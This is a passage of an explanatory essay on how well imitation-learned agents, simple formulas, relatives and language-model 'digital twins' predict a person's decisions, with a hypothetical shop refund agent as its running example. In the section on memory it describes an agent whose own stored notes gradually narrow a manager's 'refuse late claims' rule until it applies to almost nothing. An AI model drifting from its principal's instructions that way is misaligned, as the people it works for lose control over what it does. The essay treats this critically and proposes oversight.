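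The manager's inconsistency is another problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that should match an expert who sometimes slips, but without copying the slips. In the worst case, the number of recorded sequences the learner needs grows exponentially with their length. If the manager departs from her usual decision 11% of the time, about 31% of her ten-decision disputes are free of slips, but only 0.3% of her fifty-decision disputes are. If the learner can ask her about the situations it reaches, the number of sequences it needs grows only polynomially, even though her answers still contain slips. In experiments on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, learning from a noisy teacher's feedback on the learner's own attempts clearly beat behavior cloning.

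The comparison also depends on how we count the person's effort. If we count whole labelled sequences, no correction method beats cloning in general under the 2024 assumptions. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single decisions instead, and prove that correction does better than cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. Suppose a badly handled dispute can cost the shop $100, but a single mistake costs at most $5 if the manager steps in straight afterwards. Asking her is then worthwhile as long as an answer takes much less than 20 times the effort of an ordinary recorded decision. Li and Zhang also combine the two, starting from old records and then asking about single situations. This seems the natural choice for the manager, who already has two years of rulings.

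### Copying the wrong cause

A clone can also go wrong by learning to rely on something that accompanied the person's decisions without causing them. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A model trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and drives better.

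The refund agent could make the same mistake with return labels. Suppose the manager's software prints a label whenever she approves a claim, and the log lists the label with the other details. An agent that learned to approve claims with labels would match every held-out ruling. But new claims don't have labels yet, so it would refuse them all. Removing everything that happened after each decision would fix this, if the log has reliable times.

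Past decisions are harder to handle because they contain useful information as well. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving test in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one model saw the car's recent path and an otherwise identical model didn't. The model with the history was better at predicting held-out driving, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common version of the problem, in which the imitator mostly repeats the previous action. If the manager cleared her claims in batches, all the broken zips and then all the worn coats, her last ruling would predict her next one very well. An agent that learned this pattern would do badly on claims arriving in mixed order, and testing it on held-out rulings from the same batches wouldn't reveal this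 weakness.

de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of the available information, and then look for the right subset. They do this either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or by trying the resulting policies and measuring how well they do. On two simple control tasks, asking took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. It didn't work on Atari games, although trying out the policies did. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the person was looking. A shop could do something similar by logging which parts of a claim the manager opened before she ruled.

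### When the agent's decisions enter the record

Feedback can affect even unrelated claims if the agent saves its own rulings in the manager's record. Suppose the manager approved 70 of 100 claims that look alike in the log. The agent can't tell them apart, so it always picks the more likely answer and approves the next 100. The record now contains 170 approvals out of 200, or 85%. After 900 of the agent's rulings, it would contain 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. The manager is no more generous than before, and she might have refused about 270 of those 900 claims.

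The higher figure can also stop the agent from asking her. Suppose the shop starts requiring the agent to consult her whenever fewer than 80% of her past rulings on similar claims went the same way. Using her own figure of 70%, the agent would refer every one of these claims to her, but using the merged figure of 85%, it refers none.

Randomizing doesn't solve the problem. If the agent approves each claim with a probability equal to the current share of approvals, the share stays at 70% on average, but chance runs of approvals or refusals affect later rulings. In the long run, the share would settle between about 61% and 79% in 95% of cases. The record would also appear to contain thousands of her decisions, though she had made only 100 of them.

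The remedy is to record who made each decision and estimate the manager's preferences only from her own rulings. That estimate is 70% however many claims the agent handles. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with a choice between two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on her choices learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its pick like one of hers, it becomes certain that it has won, although the true chance is one half. It should treat its own choice as an intervention, which gives no evidence about what the expert knew. Similarly, the agent's approval of a coat doesn't mean that the manager had checked with the warehouse, as her own approval might.

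The agent can still learn from the effects of its decisions, as Ortega and colleagues point out. If customers whose claims it approved keep sending back worn coats, that is evidence, so the shop should keep the agent's rulings and label them as the agent's. Summaries must preserve these labels too, because a profile line such as "approves 85% of these claims" doesn't show who approved them. It would also help to record why each claim reached her, because once the agent sends her only the doubtful ones, her rulings are no longer a fair sample of how she would rule on all claims. Rulings she makes by clicking "accept" on the agent's suggestion should have a separate label, since she might have ruled differently without seeing it.

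Labels may not be enough when a language model's context window contains its own mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites findings that such mistakes cause further ones, though not when the model reasons before answering. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that showing a model only its most recent turns helps.

### Memory and the agent's own goals

So far the agent's saved rulings have distorted its estimate of what the manager would do. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that memory can also change what an agent is trying to do. People will want agents that remember solutions and lessons, and a lesson is worth storing only if it affects later actions. Most lessons just help an agent pursue the same goals, but some change how it interprets them. In the essay's example, an agent that aims to be helpful and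 honest to people stores the conclusion that some animals or AIs count as people. It then acts quite differently, even though its stated goal is the same.

A refund agent told to refuse late claims could gradually narrow that instruction through a series of reasonable notes. It might conclude from one dispute that a claim isn't late if the customer was abroad, and from another that being ill is much the same as being abroad. After a few dozen such notes, the instruction might apply to almost no claims, although nobody changed its wording.

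The argument is plausible, but the essay's evidence for it is thin, consisting of anecdotes about chatbots that claim to be self-aware and groups of models that drift into radical statements when they talk to each other at length. The essay calls for proper experiments and allows that reflection might make an agent's values more coherent, which could be good or bad. Its claim that no agent yet directed its own long-term memory is out of date, since ChatGPT now rewrites its notes in the background. Preventing such changes altogether would be difficult, because a note that narrows the manager's rule looks much like one that applies it correctly. The shop could at least store the agent's conclusions separately from the manager's instructions and have her approve any conclusion that would alter which claims a rule covers.

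## How well people and simple formulas predict another person's judgment

If the manager had no agent, a colleague would rule on her claims while she was on holiday and would get some of them wrong too. To judge an agent fairly, we need to know how well people predict each other's decisions. Researchers have studied this mostly in hospitals, where relatives decide for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Psychologists have also tested simple formulas that copy an expert's past decisions, and these do surprisingly well.

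### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Researchers can't ask someone in a coma whether the surrogate chose correctly, so they use imaginary cases. For example, they ask a patient who can still make her own decisions whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if a stroke had left her in a coma, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer.

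*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68% of the answers correctly. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

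Later work gives a similar figure but is less clear on whether discussing preferences makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. In one study it covers, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were markedly more accurate. In another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites evidence that discussions only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A longer record might likewise lead an agent to ask fewer questions without deciding any better.

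Part of the error may also come from relatives who could have predicted the patient's choice but were trying to do what was best for her. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. It also cites a review in which accuracy improved when researchers specifically told relatives to use substituted judgment.

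A simple rule that uses no information about the patient's character or past is a harder baseline for the surrogates' 68% than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same three researchers tested such a rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.) On average, knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no advantage over knowing what most Americans want, though they may still have known things that the rule left out, since the two could have been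 right about different patients.

Agreement can be very high even when surrogates barely distinguish patients who want a treatment from those who don't. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of the surrogates said yes, so matching surrogates with patients at random would have given an agreement of 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%. Kappa, a standard measure, divides the improvement over random matching by the largest improvement possible: (96 − 95.1) ÷ (100 − 95.1) ≈ 0.18. For a question about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, which is slightly worse than random matching.

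*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Some of the surrogates' errors must therefore come from patients who would have answered differently on another day. The figure counts patients, not answers, so it doesn't mean that surrogates can be right at most 70% of the time.

### Formulas that copy an expert

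In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's past decisions and then uses the formula in place of the expert. In the classic study, from 1970, Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of clinical psychologists who had decided from personality test scores whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each clinician's judgments. Most of the formulas predicted the patients' actual diagnoses more accurately than the clinicians did, even though Goldberg hadn't used the diagnoses to fit them. Robyn Dawes found the same for a university committee that selected graduate students.

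A formula that copies a person's judgment can be more accurate than the person because it is more consistent. Suppose the manager estimates from the claim form how worn a coat is, and the warehouse later measures the wear. She goes by the number of days since delivery, the season and the customer's earlier returns, but she guesses higher when she is tired and lower after a friendly email. These errors go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out when we fit a single set of weights to hundreds of her estimates.

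Psychologists describe this with the lens model equation, which uses four correlations:

- Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the facts on the form predicts the actual wear.
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the same facts predicts her estimates, so it falls when she is inconsistent.
- G is how closely the two weighted sums agree, so it is high if she gives the facts the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is high if she notices something useful that the weighted sum misses.

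The correlation between her estimates and the actual wear is then

G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²),

while the formula that copies her achieves G·Rₑ. Say G is 0.9 and both Rₑ and Rₛ are 0.8. If C is zero, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58 and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If C is 0.5, she gains another 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 and reaches about 0.76, which beats the formula. With these numbers, she is the better judge whenever C is above 0.4.

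*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) analyzes these statistics for 249 tasks from about five decades of research. Meta-analyses have found that the formula usually does better than the expert, and that it is more successful when both can be checked against an objective outcome. Most refund rulings have no such outcome. Warehouse staff can measure how worn an item is, but nobody can measure whether a loyal customer deserves an exception.

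Dawes also found that formulas did well with equal weights, or even with random weights that had the right sign. In those cases, the expert was useful mainly for identifying which facts mattered and in which direction. A formula that copies the manager could likewise do well without capturing much that is particular to her, so its score should be compared with that of an equal-weight formula.

The formula leaves out the manager's response to rare facts. Suppose the customer's photo shows a ski pass still hanging from the coat's zip. The manager would see at once that someone had worn the coat, but a formula based on dates and past returns would give the same estimate with or without the pass. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula could predict his next visit very well, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should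 ignore the prediction. Adding a term for ski passes wouldn't help much, because a few hundred claims might contain only one, and the next unusual claim will involve something else. A language model can infer from the ski pass in the photo that the coat was worn. This ability to interpret unusual facts is probably its biggest advantage over a formula, though it can also react to details that the manager would ignore.

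### A person's noise and a person's policy

An agent that learns from the manager's record could aim to reproduce her choices, including their noise, or the policy behind them, which is how she would rule on a type of claim if her good and bad days averaged out. Suppose she pays 80 out of every 100 claims of some type, and only her mood decides which. An agent that copies the noise would pay each claim with 80% probability, while an agent that copies her policy would pay them all. The second agent would agree with her more often because it adds no noise of its own.

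The noisy agent is better for some purposes, such as forecasting the shop's refund bill, because it pays about 80 claims, as the manager would. But the consistent agent is clearly better for ruling on real claims, since there is no reason to refuse 20 customers at random just because the manager would have.

A formula that copies the manager's policy can copy its faults too. Averaging removes only the errors that vary, and her favouritism towards customers who threaten a bad review doesn't vary much. If the formula takes threats into account, it will favour those customers more reliably than she does. Its decisions would then match her policy more closely than her own do, but they would be further from what she intends.

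Noise is also hard to separate from rare facts, because both show up as departures from the formula. If the manager refuses one claim out of fifty similar ones, she may have been tired or she may have seen a ski pass. We could give her the same fifty claims again a few weeks later. If she refuses the same one, something in the file probably explains it. Having her briefly write down her reason when she decides would take much less work.

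Disagreement between people is different from noise in one person's judgment. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. About 17% of the people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' answers. This doesn't show that any one person wavers, because people who never waver can still disagree with each other. The more important finding for an agent is that when the options included something like tossing a coin, people chose it far more often than the models did. If the manager really can't decide whether to pay a claim, she has no policy on it, so an agent that confidently pays it is following a policy it made up.

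### Predicting a patient's wishes from her own records

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a system quite similar to the manager's agent. They open with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. An older proposal would predict her wishes from surveys of similar people. Earp and colleagues would instead fine-tune a language model on her own emails, medical records, past treatment choices and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have. The manager may also have preferences about how decisions are made. She might be happy for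 an agent to decide cases about zips but want a human to answer anyone who writes about a bereavement.

Critics doubted that such a system could respect a patient's autonomy without understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to understand a patient's reasons either. If a daughter correctly reports that her father refused a ventilator, doctors don't ignore her just because she can't explain why he did. This seems right for a situation the father discussed. In a new situation his reasons matter more, because they determine whether his refusal still applies. If he refused because he feared months on a machine, he might well accept one for two days after an operation.

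They also disagree about how accurate the system must be. The 2024 proposal required only that it be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report the objection that a system meant to question surrogates or settle disputes between them should be demonstrably better than they are. They concede that their case is strongest if the gain in accuracy is large, but argue that a system no better than a surrogate could still help patients who have no surrogate. This argument is harder to make because the crude rule from 2007 already matches surrogates' accuracy without using anyone's email.

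Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to the whole design. She argues that if the patient's records contain relevant statements, doctors and family should read those directly, with their dates and circumstances. If the records don't, the model will fill the gap with what is typical of people in general and present it as the patient's own view. She would rather have a search system that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word. The risk of passing off a typical view as the patient's is serious, because a guess in the patient's own style could easily persuade a distressed family. But her argument leaves out preferences that appear only across many choices. A formula fitted to 500 rulings could estimate how much weight the manager gives to loyalty compared with lateness, which no single ruling shows. An agent could combine the two approaches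 by showing its prediction beside the past rulings most similar to the new claim.

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest test on real people is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by a team that included two of their critics, Starke and Jox. The team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and conventional machine learning, not a language model, to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions of the predictor were more accurate than the participants' partners. One version used only demographic data, so the predictor could beat partners without more individual information.

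The tests with language models are weaker evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 received 28 treatment choices by each of 50 synthetic patients and correctly predicted 70.5% of their other choices. Its accuracy was 53% with five choices per patient and 64% with ten. The same team's second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), used 605 synthetic patients who chose between kidneys. Accuracy rose only from 75.5% with one past choice to 80.0% with five.

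A statistical model generated the synthetic patients in the kidney study, giving each one a set of weights and some random noise. The study therefore tests how well GPT-4 recovers a formula. Real patients with unusual reasons that the formula leaves out, such as refusing a kidney because a sister died after a transplant, would probably be harder to predict. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between people and an early language-model prototype, but doesn't give the number of participants or a baseline.

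Dickerson and colleagues also trained language models further on a small set of people's kidney decisions. The models' choices moved substantially closer to those of people in general, and the models expressed indecision more often, though their uncertainty still didn't fully match people's. But the crude rule from 2007 also matches the choices of people in general, so this result doesn't show that a model can learn one person's policy. A weighted sum takes minutes to fit to the manager's rulings, so the shop should check that its agent predicts her rulings better than that sum does before giving the agent her claims.

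## Experiments that compare a model's answers with the person's own

Most of the patients in those language-model tests were synthetic, but social scientists have run much larger tests on real people. They collect a long record from each volunteer, give it to a language model, ask the model new questions, and compare its answers with the volunteer's own. A Stanford-led team found that a rich record makes the model considerably more accurate. A team at Columbia found that over 500 answers per person were hardly more useful than the person's age, politics and other demographics. Both results look sound, and the differences between the studies suggest when a record is likely to help.

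### Two hours of conversation

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults for a two-hour conversation with an AI interviewer. It asked for their life story, then about subjects such as race and experiences of arrest, and generated about 80 follow-up questions per person. The participants then took a personality test, played five games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' opinions and circumstances for decades. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and gave the same survey answer 79.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 answered the survey in each person's place, using different parts of the record but never the person's own answer to the question.

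A program that always picked the sample's most common answer would match 59.3% of people's answers. The last column below shows how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% the model closed.

| What the model had | Answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency | Share of the room above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| A paragraph of self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
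| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

The first version of the paper, which used an older model, reported that agents built from interviews matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when asked again. Later papers often quote this figure. Agents given only demographics score 76% on the same measure, though they are barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Agents given interviews and surveys do substantially better, closing half to two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

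Some of the gain came from looking up answers. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model something to infer it from for about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Longer interviews added fairly little. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the model still matched 67.1% of the answers, which preserves about three quarters of the gain. (Three of the authors later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though they had collected the data and run the first analyses by then.)

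### Five hundred answers and new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset built for the same purpose. Over four sessions, 2,058 US adults spent nearly two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The team held back 88 of each person's answers, which came from experiments on biased judgment and a shopping task, and gave a language model the rest. The model's predictions of the missing answers scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% when people answered again and 59.2% for random answers. But random answers are a weak baseline, and the team didn't test a model that knew only demographics.

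For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. Before each study, the researchers registered the outcomes they would measure, 164 in all, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in each person's place, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

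| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved the model's accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, which could easily be chance, and by 0.014 over no information about the person. On a seven-point scale, 0.014 is less than a tenth of a point, while the average error was about one and a half points.

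The scoring partly explains why these figures are so close together. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one point out of a possible six and scores 0.833. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answered 4 would score 0.714. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on their survey, which gives no credit for staying near the middle. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing, also warns that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has captured the individual.

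### Ranking people without matching them

The record improved the correlation more, raising it from 0.145 to 0.197, but that is still weak, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Agents can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, as when the four managers' agents each paid $20 too much on the damaged coat but their payments still put the managers in the right order.

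Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics answer 3 for both people, while twins given the full record answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point for each person, but only the full record puts the two people in the right order. In the actual data on this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

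Getting the order right may be more valuable, because a constant error is easy to fix. A few dozen of each manager's own rulings would reveal the extra $20, and the shop could subtract it. The shop can't fix an agent that pays too much on some claims and too little on others unless it knows which are which. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* makes the same point about groups of people. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would keep the average and the spread the same but remove all information about individuals, and correcting the average wouldn't restore it.

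### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the twins' errors. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with a full record differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they were supposed to copy, but by only 0.175 from those of the model given no information about anyone.

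They were closest to twins built from demographics alone, at 0.132, which Peng and colleagues call stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* explains that this means answering like an average woman instead of a particular one. If the refund agent had this fault, it would rule like a typical customer service manager. The manager might not notice for some time, because she rules the way a typical manager would on most claims.

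Representation bias means that the twins copied some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. Ideological bias means that the twins' answers leaned in particular directions. In the new studies, their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people's were, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. The difference was starker in the original Twin-2K-500 answers, where about 45% of people supported increased deportations, whereas 74% of their twins opposed them.

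The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. People are more likely to pick a product when it sits between two more extreme options, but the twins didn't show this effect. The twins also know more than the people they imitate. In Twin-2K-500, researchers asked people to estimate the number of African countries in the UN after showing them a high or a low number, and the number affected people's estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer, 54. When the choice was between a flu with a 10% risk of death and a vaccine with a 5% risk, about 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

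A hyper-rational agent might sometimes serve its principal better than an accurate copy would. If the manager had misremembered the price of a coat, she would want her agent to use the correct price. But some people who refused the vaccine may believe it is worse to die from something they chose to take than from an illness. An agent that accepted the vaccine for them would be correcting a view they might not consider a mistake.

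People are also poor at predicting where twins will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mainly researchers and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for people and for twins. The experts' predictions were consistent with the effect on people in all five experiments but missed the effect on twins in three. The manager probably couldn't rely on intuition to decide which of her agent's rulings to check.

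Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions in their own data. When the model had only demographics, 75% of its answers matched those of a model with no information about the person, and 61% matched the person's own. With the interviews and surveys, 64% matched the no-information model's answers and 73% matched the person's. The full record also reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, which is no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answer. Partisan lean was close to zero with or without the record. The record did not make the model any less hyper-rational in the money games.

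### Why the two teams reached different impressions

The teams often calculated correlation differently. For personality, Park and colleagues correlated each person's scores on five traits with their twin's scores, then averaged the results over all participants. A twin can do well with little information about the person, because most people have similar profiles. In Twin-2K-500, for example, the average score was 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A model given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 this way, though its average error was the same as if it had predicted the sample's average scores for everyone. Peng and colleagues calculated a correlation across people for each question, so twins that all gave the same answer would get no credit.

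This can't explain the whole difference, because even the uncorrected correlation of 0.64 on Park and colleagues' ordered survey questions is far above 0.197.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Many questions in the General Social Survey are closely related. When predicting whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong, for example, the model had access to that person's answer about sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. Decades of published results also show which opinions tend to go together, and a language model's training data presumably includes some of them. Many of the Columbia questions, by contrast, were new, and a personality test doesn't obviously reveal what someone thinks of hiring algorithms. Familiar material changed the twins' behaviour within the Columbia studies too. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected, and the twins did so strongly in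 a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one.

Interviews and surveys did equally well overall in Park and colleagues' data, so the difference between them seems less important than it first appears. Interviews better predicted people's background, work and religion, and surveys better predicted their attitudes, roughly as we would expect if a record helps most with the subjects it covers. The age of the model is not an obvious explanation either, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall. The most direct test would be to interview the Columbia participants and have their twins answer the new questions again.

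If this reading is right, the manager's record should be quite useful for claims like those she has already decided. An agent that uses her rulings on coats to decide about more coats is much like a model that predicts survey answers from related ones. If the shop starts selling sofas, or a customer asks for an apology instead of a refund, the agent is more like the Columbia twins.

### Relevance, measurement and ordinary statistics

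Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six other models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, no real improvement on the original 71.7%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and no better than chance on about half the tasks, but correlations within each person in the same dataset were medium to large. The twins' answers tended towards the middle, too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. One newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 effects the experiments tested for, while the others reproduced between five and seven.

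Zhang and Ma also varied the information they gave the models and had them fill in a personality test as each person. The earlier answers most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the whole record, and occasionally better. Demographics and answers to the bias experiments worked less well. In a separate dataset from the pandemic, telling the model the date of a survey and what was happening at the time barely changed its accuracy, although the model could usually identify the date when asked. An agent might likewise read the date on an old ruling without giving it much weight.

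They mainly asked whether a twin's personality score means the same thing as a person's. A trait score combines several test items, some more closely tied to the trait than others. If a twin's items fit together differently, it can reach the same score for different reasons. On the Twin-2K-500 personality test, no set of twins matched the human pattern, and more than half the items differed significantly in how strongly they were tied to their trait. A shop that checked only the refund agent's totals could miss the same problem. The agent might refund exactly as many claims as the manager would, but approve more claims for worn coats and fewer for broken zips.

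Simple statistics can correct some of these errors. Zhang and Ma used real answers from some of the participants to estimate how far off the twins were on each item, and then corrected everyone else's twins. This removed most of the error in the average trait scores but improved the correlations across people very little, as expected from the shuffling argument.

Ordinary machine learning can also match the twins. Peng and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, on some participants' answers to each new question, then used the trees to predict the others' answers. The trees needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 people's answers and the full record, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 earlier answers therefore seem to contain limited information about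 the new questions, and a better language model might not extract much more.

On Park and colleagues' survey, similar trees matched 72.6% of the answers, almost the same as Claude's 72.8%. The best result, 75.2%, came from a smaller language model that the researchers had trained on other participants' records and answers. The same model reached only 62.2% when trained on demographics instead of the rich records. *From Five Dimensions to Many* reports a comparable result for personality. Given 816 people's answers to one personality test, language models predicted the same people's answers on nine other scales almost as accurately as algorithms trained on the data.

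Unlike Claude, though, the trees need other people's answers to the question they are predicting. A language model might therefore be the only option for a claim unlike any the shop had seen, even if it did no better on ordinary claims.

### Getting more from the same record

Reorganizing a person's record can improve a twin without adding to the record. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), a model rewrote each person's Twin-2K-500 answers as a profile with three parts: background, decision procedure and evaluation. Two small GPT-5.4 models were about 1.2 to 1.3 points more accurate with the profile than with the raw transcript. The evaluation part seems to account for the gain, because adding it to a profile that had only the other two parts raised accuracy by a similar amount.

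*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a larger improvement. Its method learns which earlier answers matter for a particular question and in which direction they should shift the prediction. With one of the same models, exact matches rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. These figures aren't comparable with the original twins' 71.7%, which included partial credit for near misses. The method also shows which answers went into a prediction, so the manager could check whether her agent had refused a claim because of the worn lining or the customer's tone.

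Replacing the full record with a profile can lower accuracy. When Toubia and colleagues used a short summary instead, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Peng and colleagues used a summary about a tenth as long as the full record, and it did about as well. Their summary included details such as how each person's personality scores compared with other people's. What the summary keeps probably matters a good deal, so a shop that wants to use one should test it against the raw rulings first.

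### What survey answers leave out

Nearly all these results concern what people say. Park and colleagues' games come closest to action, because participants' choices could affect how much they were paid. In one game, people decided how to split $5 with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. So the model had room to improve, but the surveys and two-hour interviews didn't make its predictions more accurate than demographics did.

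Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express, but may not capture how those values hold up when money or reputation is at stake. The manager's favouritism could be an example. In an interview, she would probably say, sincerely, that she treats all customers alike. An agent that learned from the interview would therefore predict her rulings less accurately than one that had copied the favouritism, though it would be closer to what she wants. A survey question about whether she treats customers equally would score the interview-trained agent as correct, but wouldn't reveal that she favours some customers in her rulings.

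Surveys also leave out much of the work of deciding. The researchers choose the question and list the possible answers, whereas a refund agent has to recognize that an angry email contains a claim, come up with its own options, and deal with the customer's reply. A wrong answer in a survey has no consequences for anyone, and none of the participants had authorized their twin to act for them.

The records were also unusual, because researchers had collected them to build twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that published work lacks twins built from the kinds of data that companies already gather, for example through loyalty programmes. The manager's log is closer to that kind of data. It contains almost nothing about her childhood or personality, but it records thousands of decisions that cost the shop real money.

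## Tests on records of what people actually did

Software has learned from records of real decisions for over thirty years. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes a calendar assistant that learned from a few users' scheduling decisions. Such a record can be collected without a questionnaire, and each new appointment tests what the assistant has learned. Researchers have since run similar tests on online shopping and phone use, with far more data.

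### Predicting a shopper's next click

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 shoppers who had agreed to share their data. A model received a text version of the shopper's current page, along with the earlier pages and actions from that session. It had to predict whether the shopper would next click on something, search or close the window. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the button clicked or the words typed in the search box.

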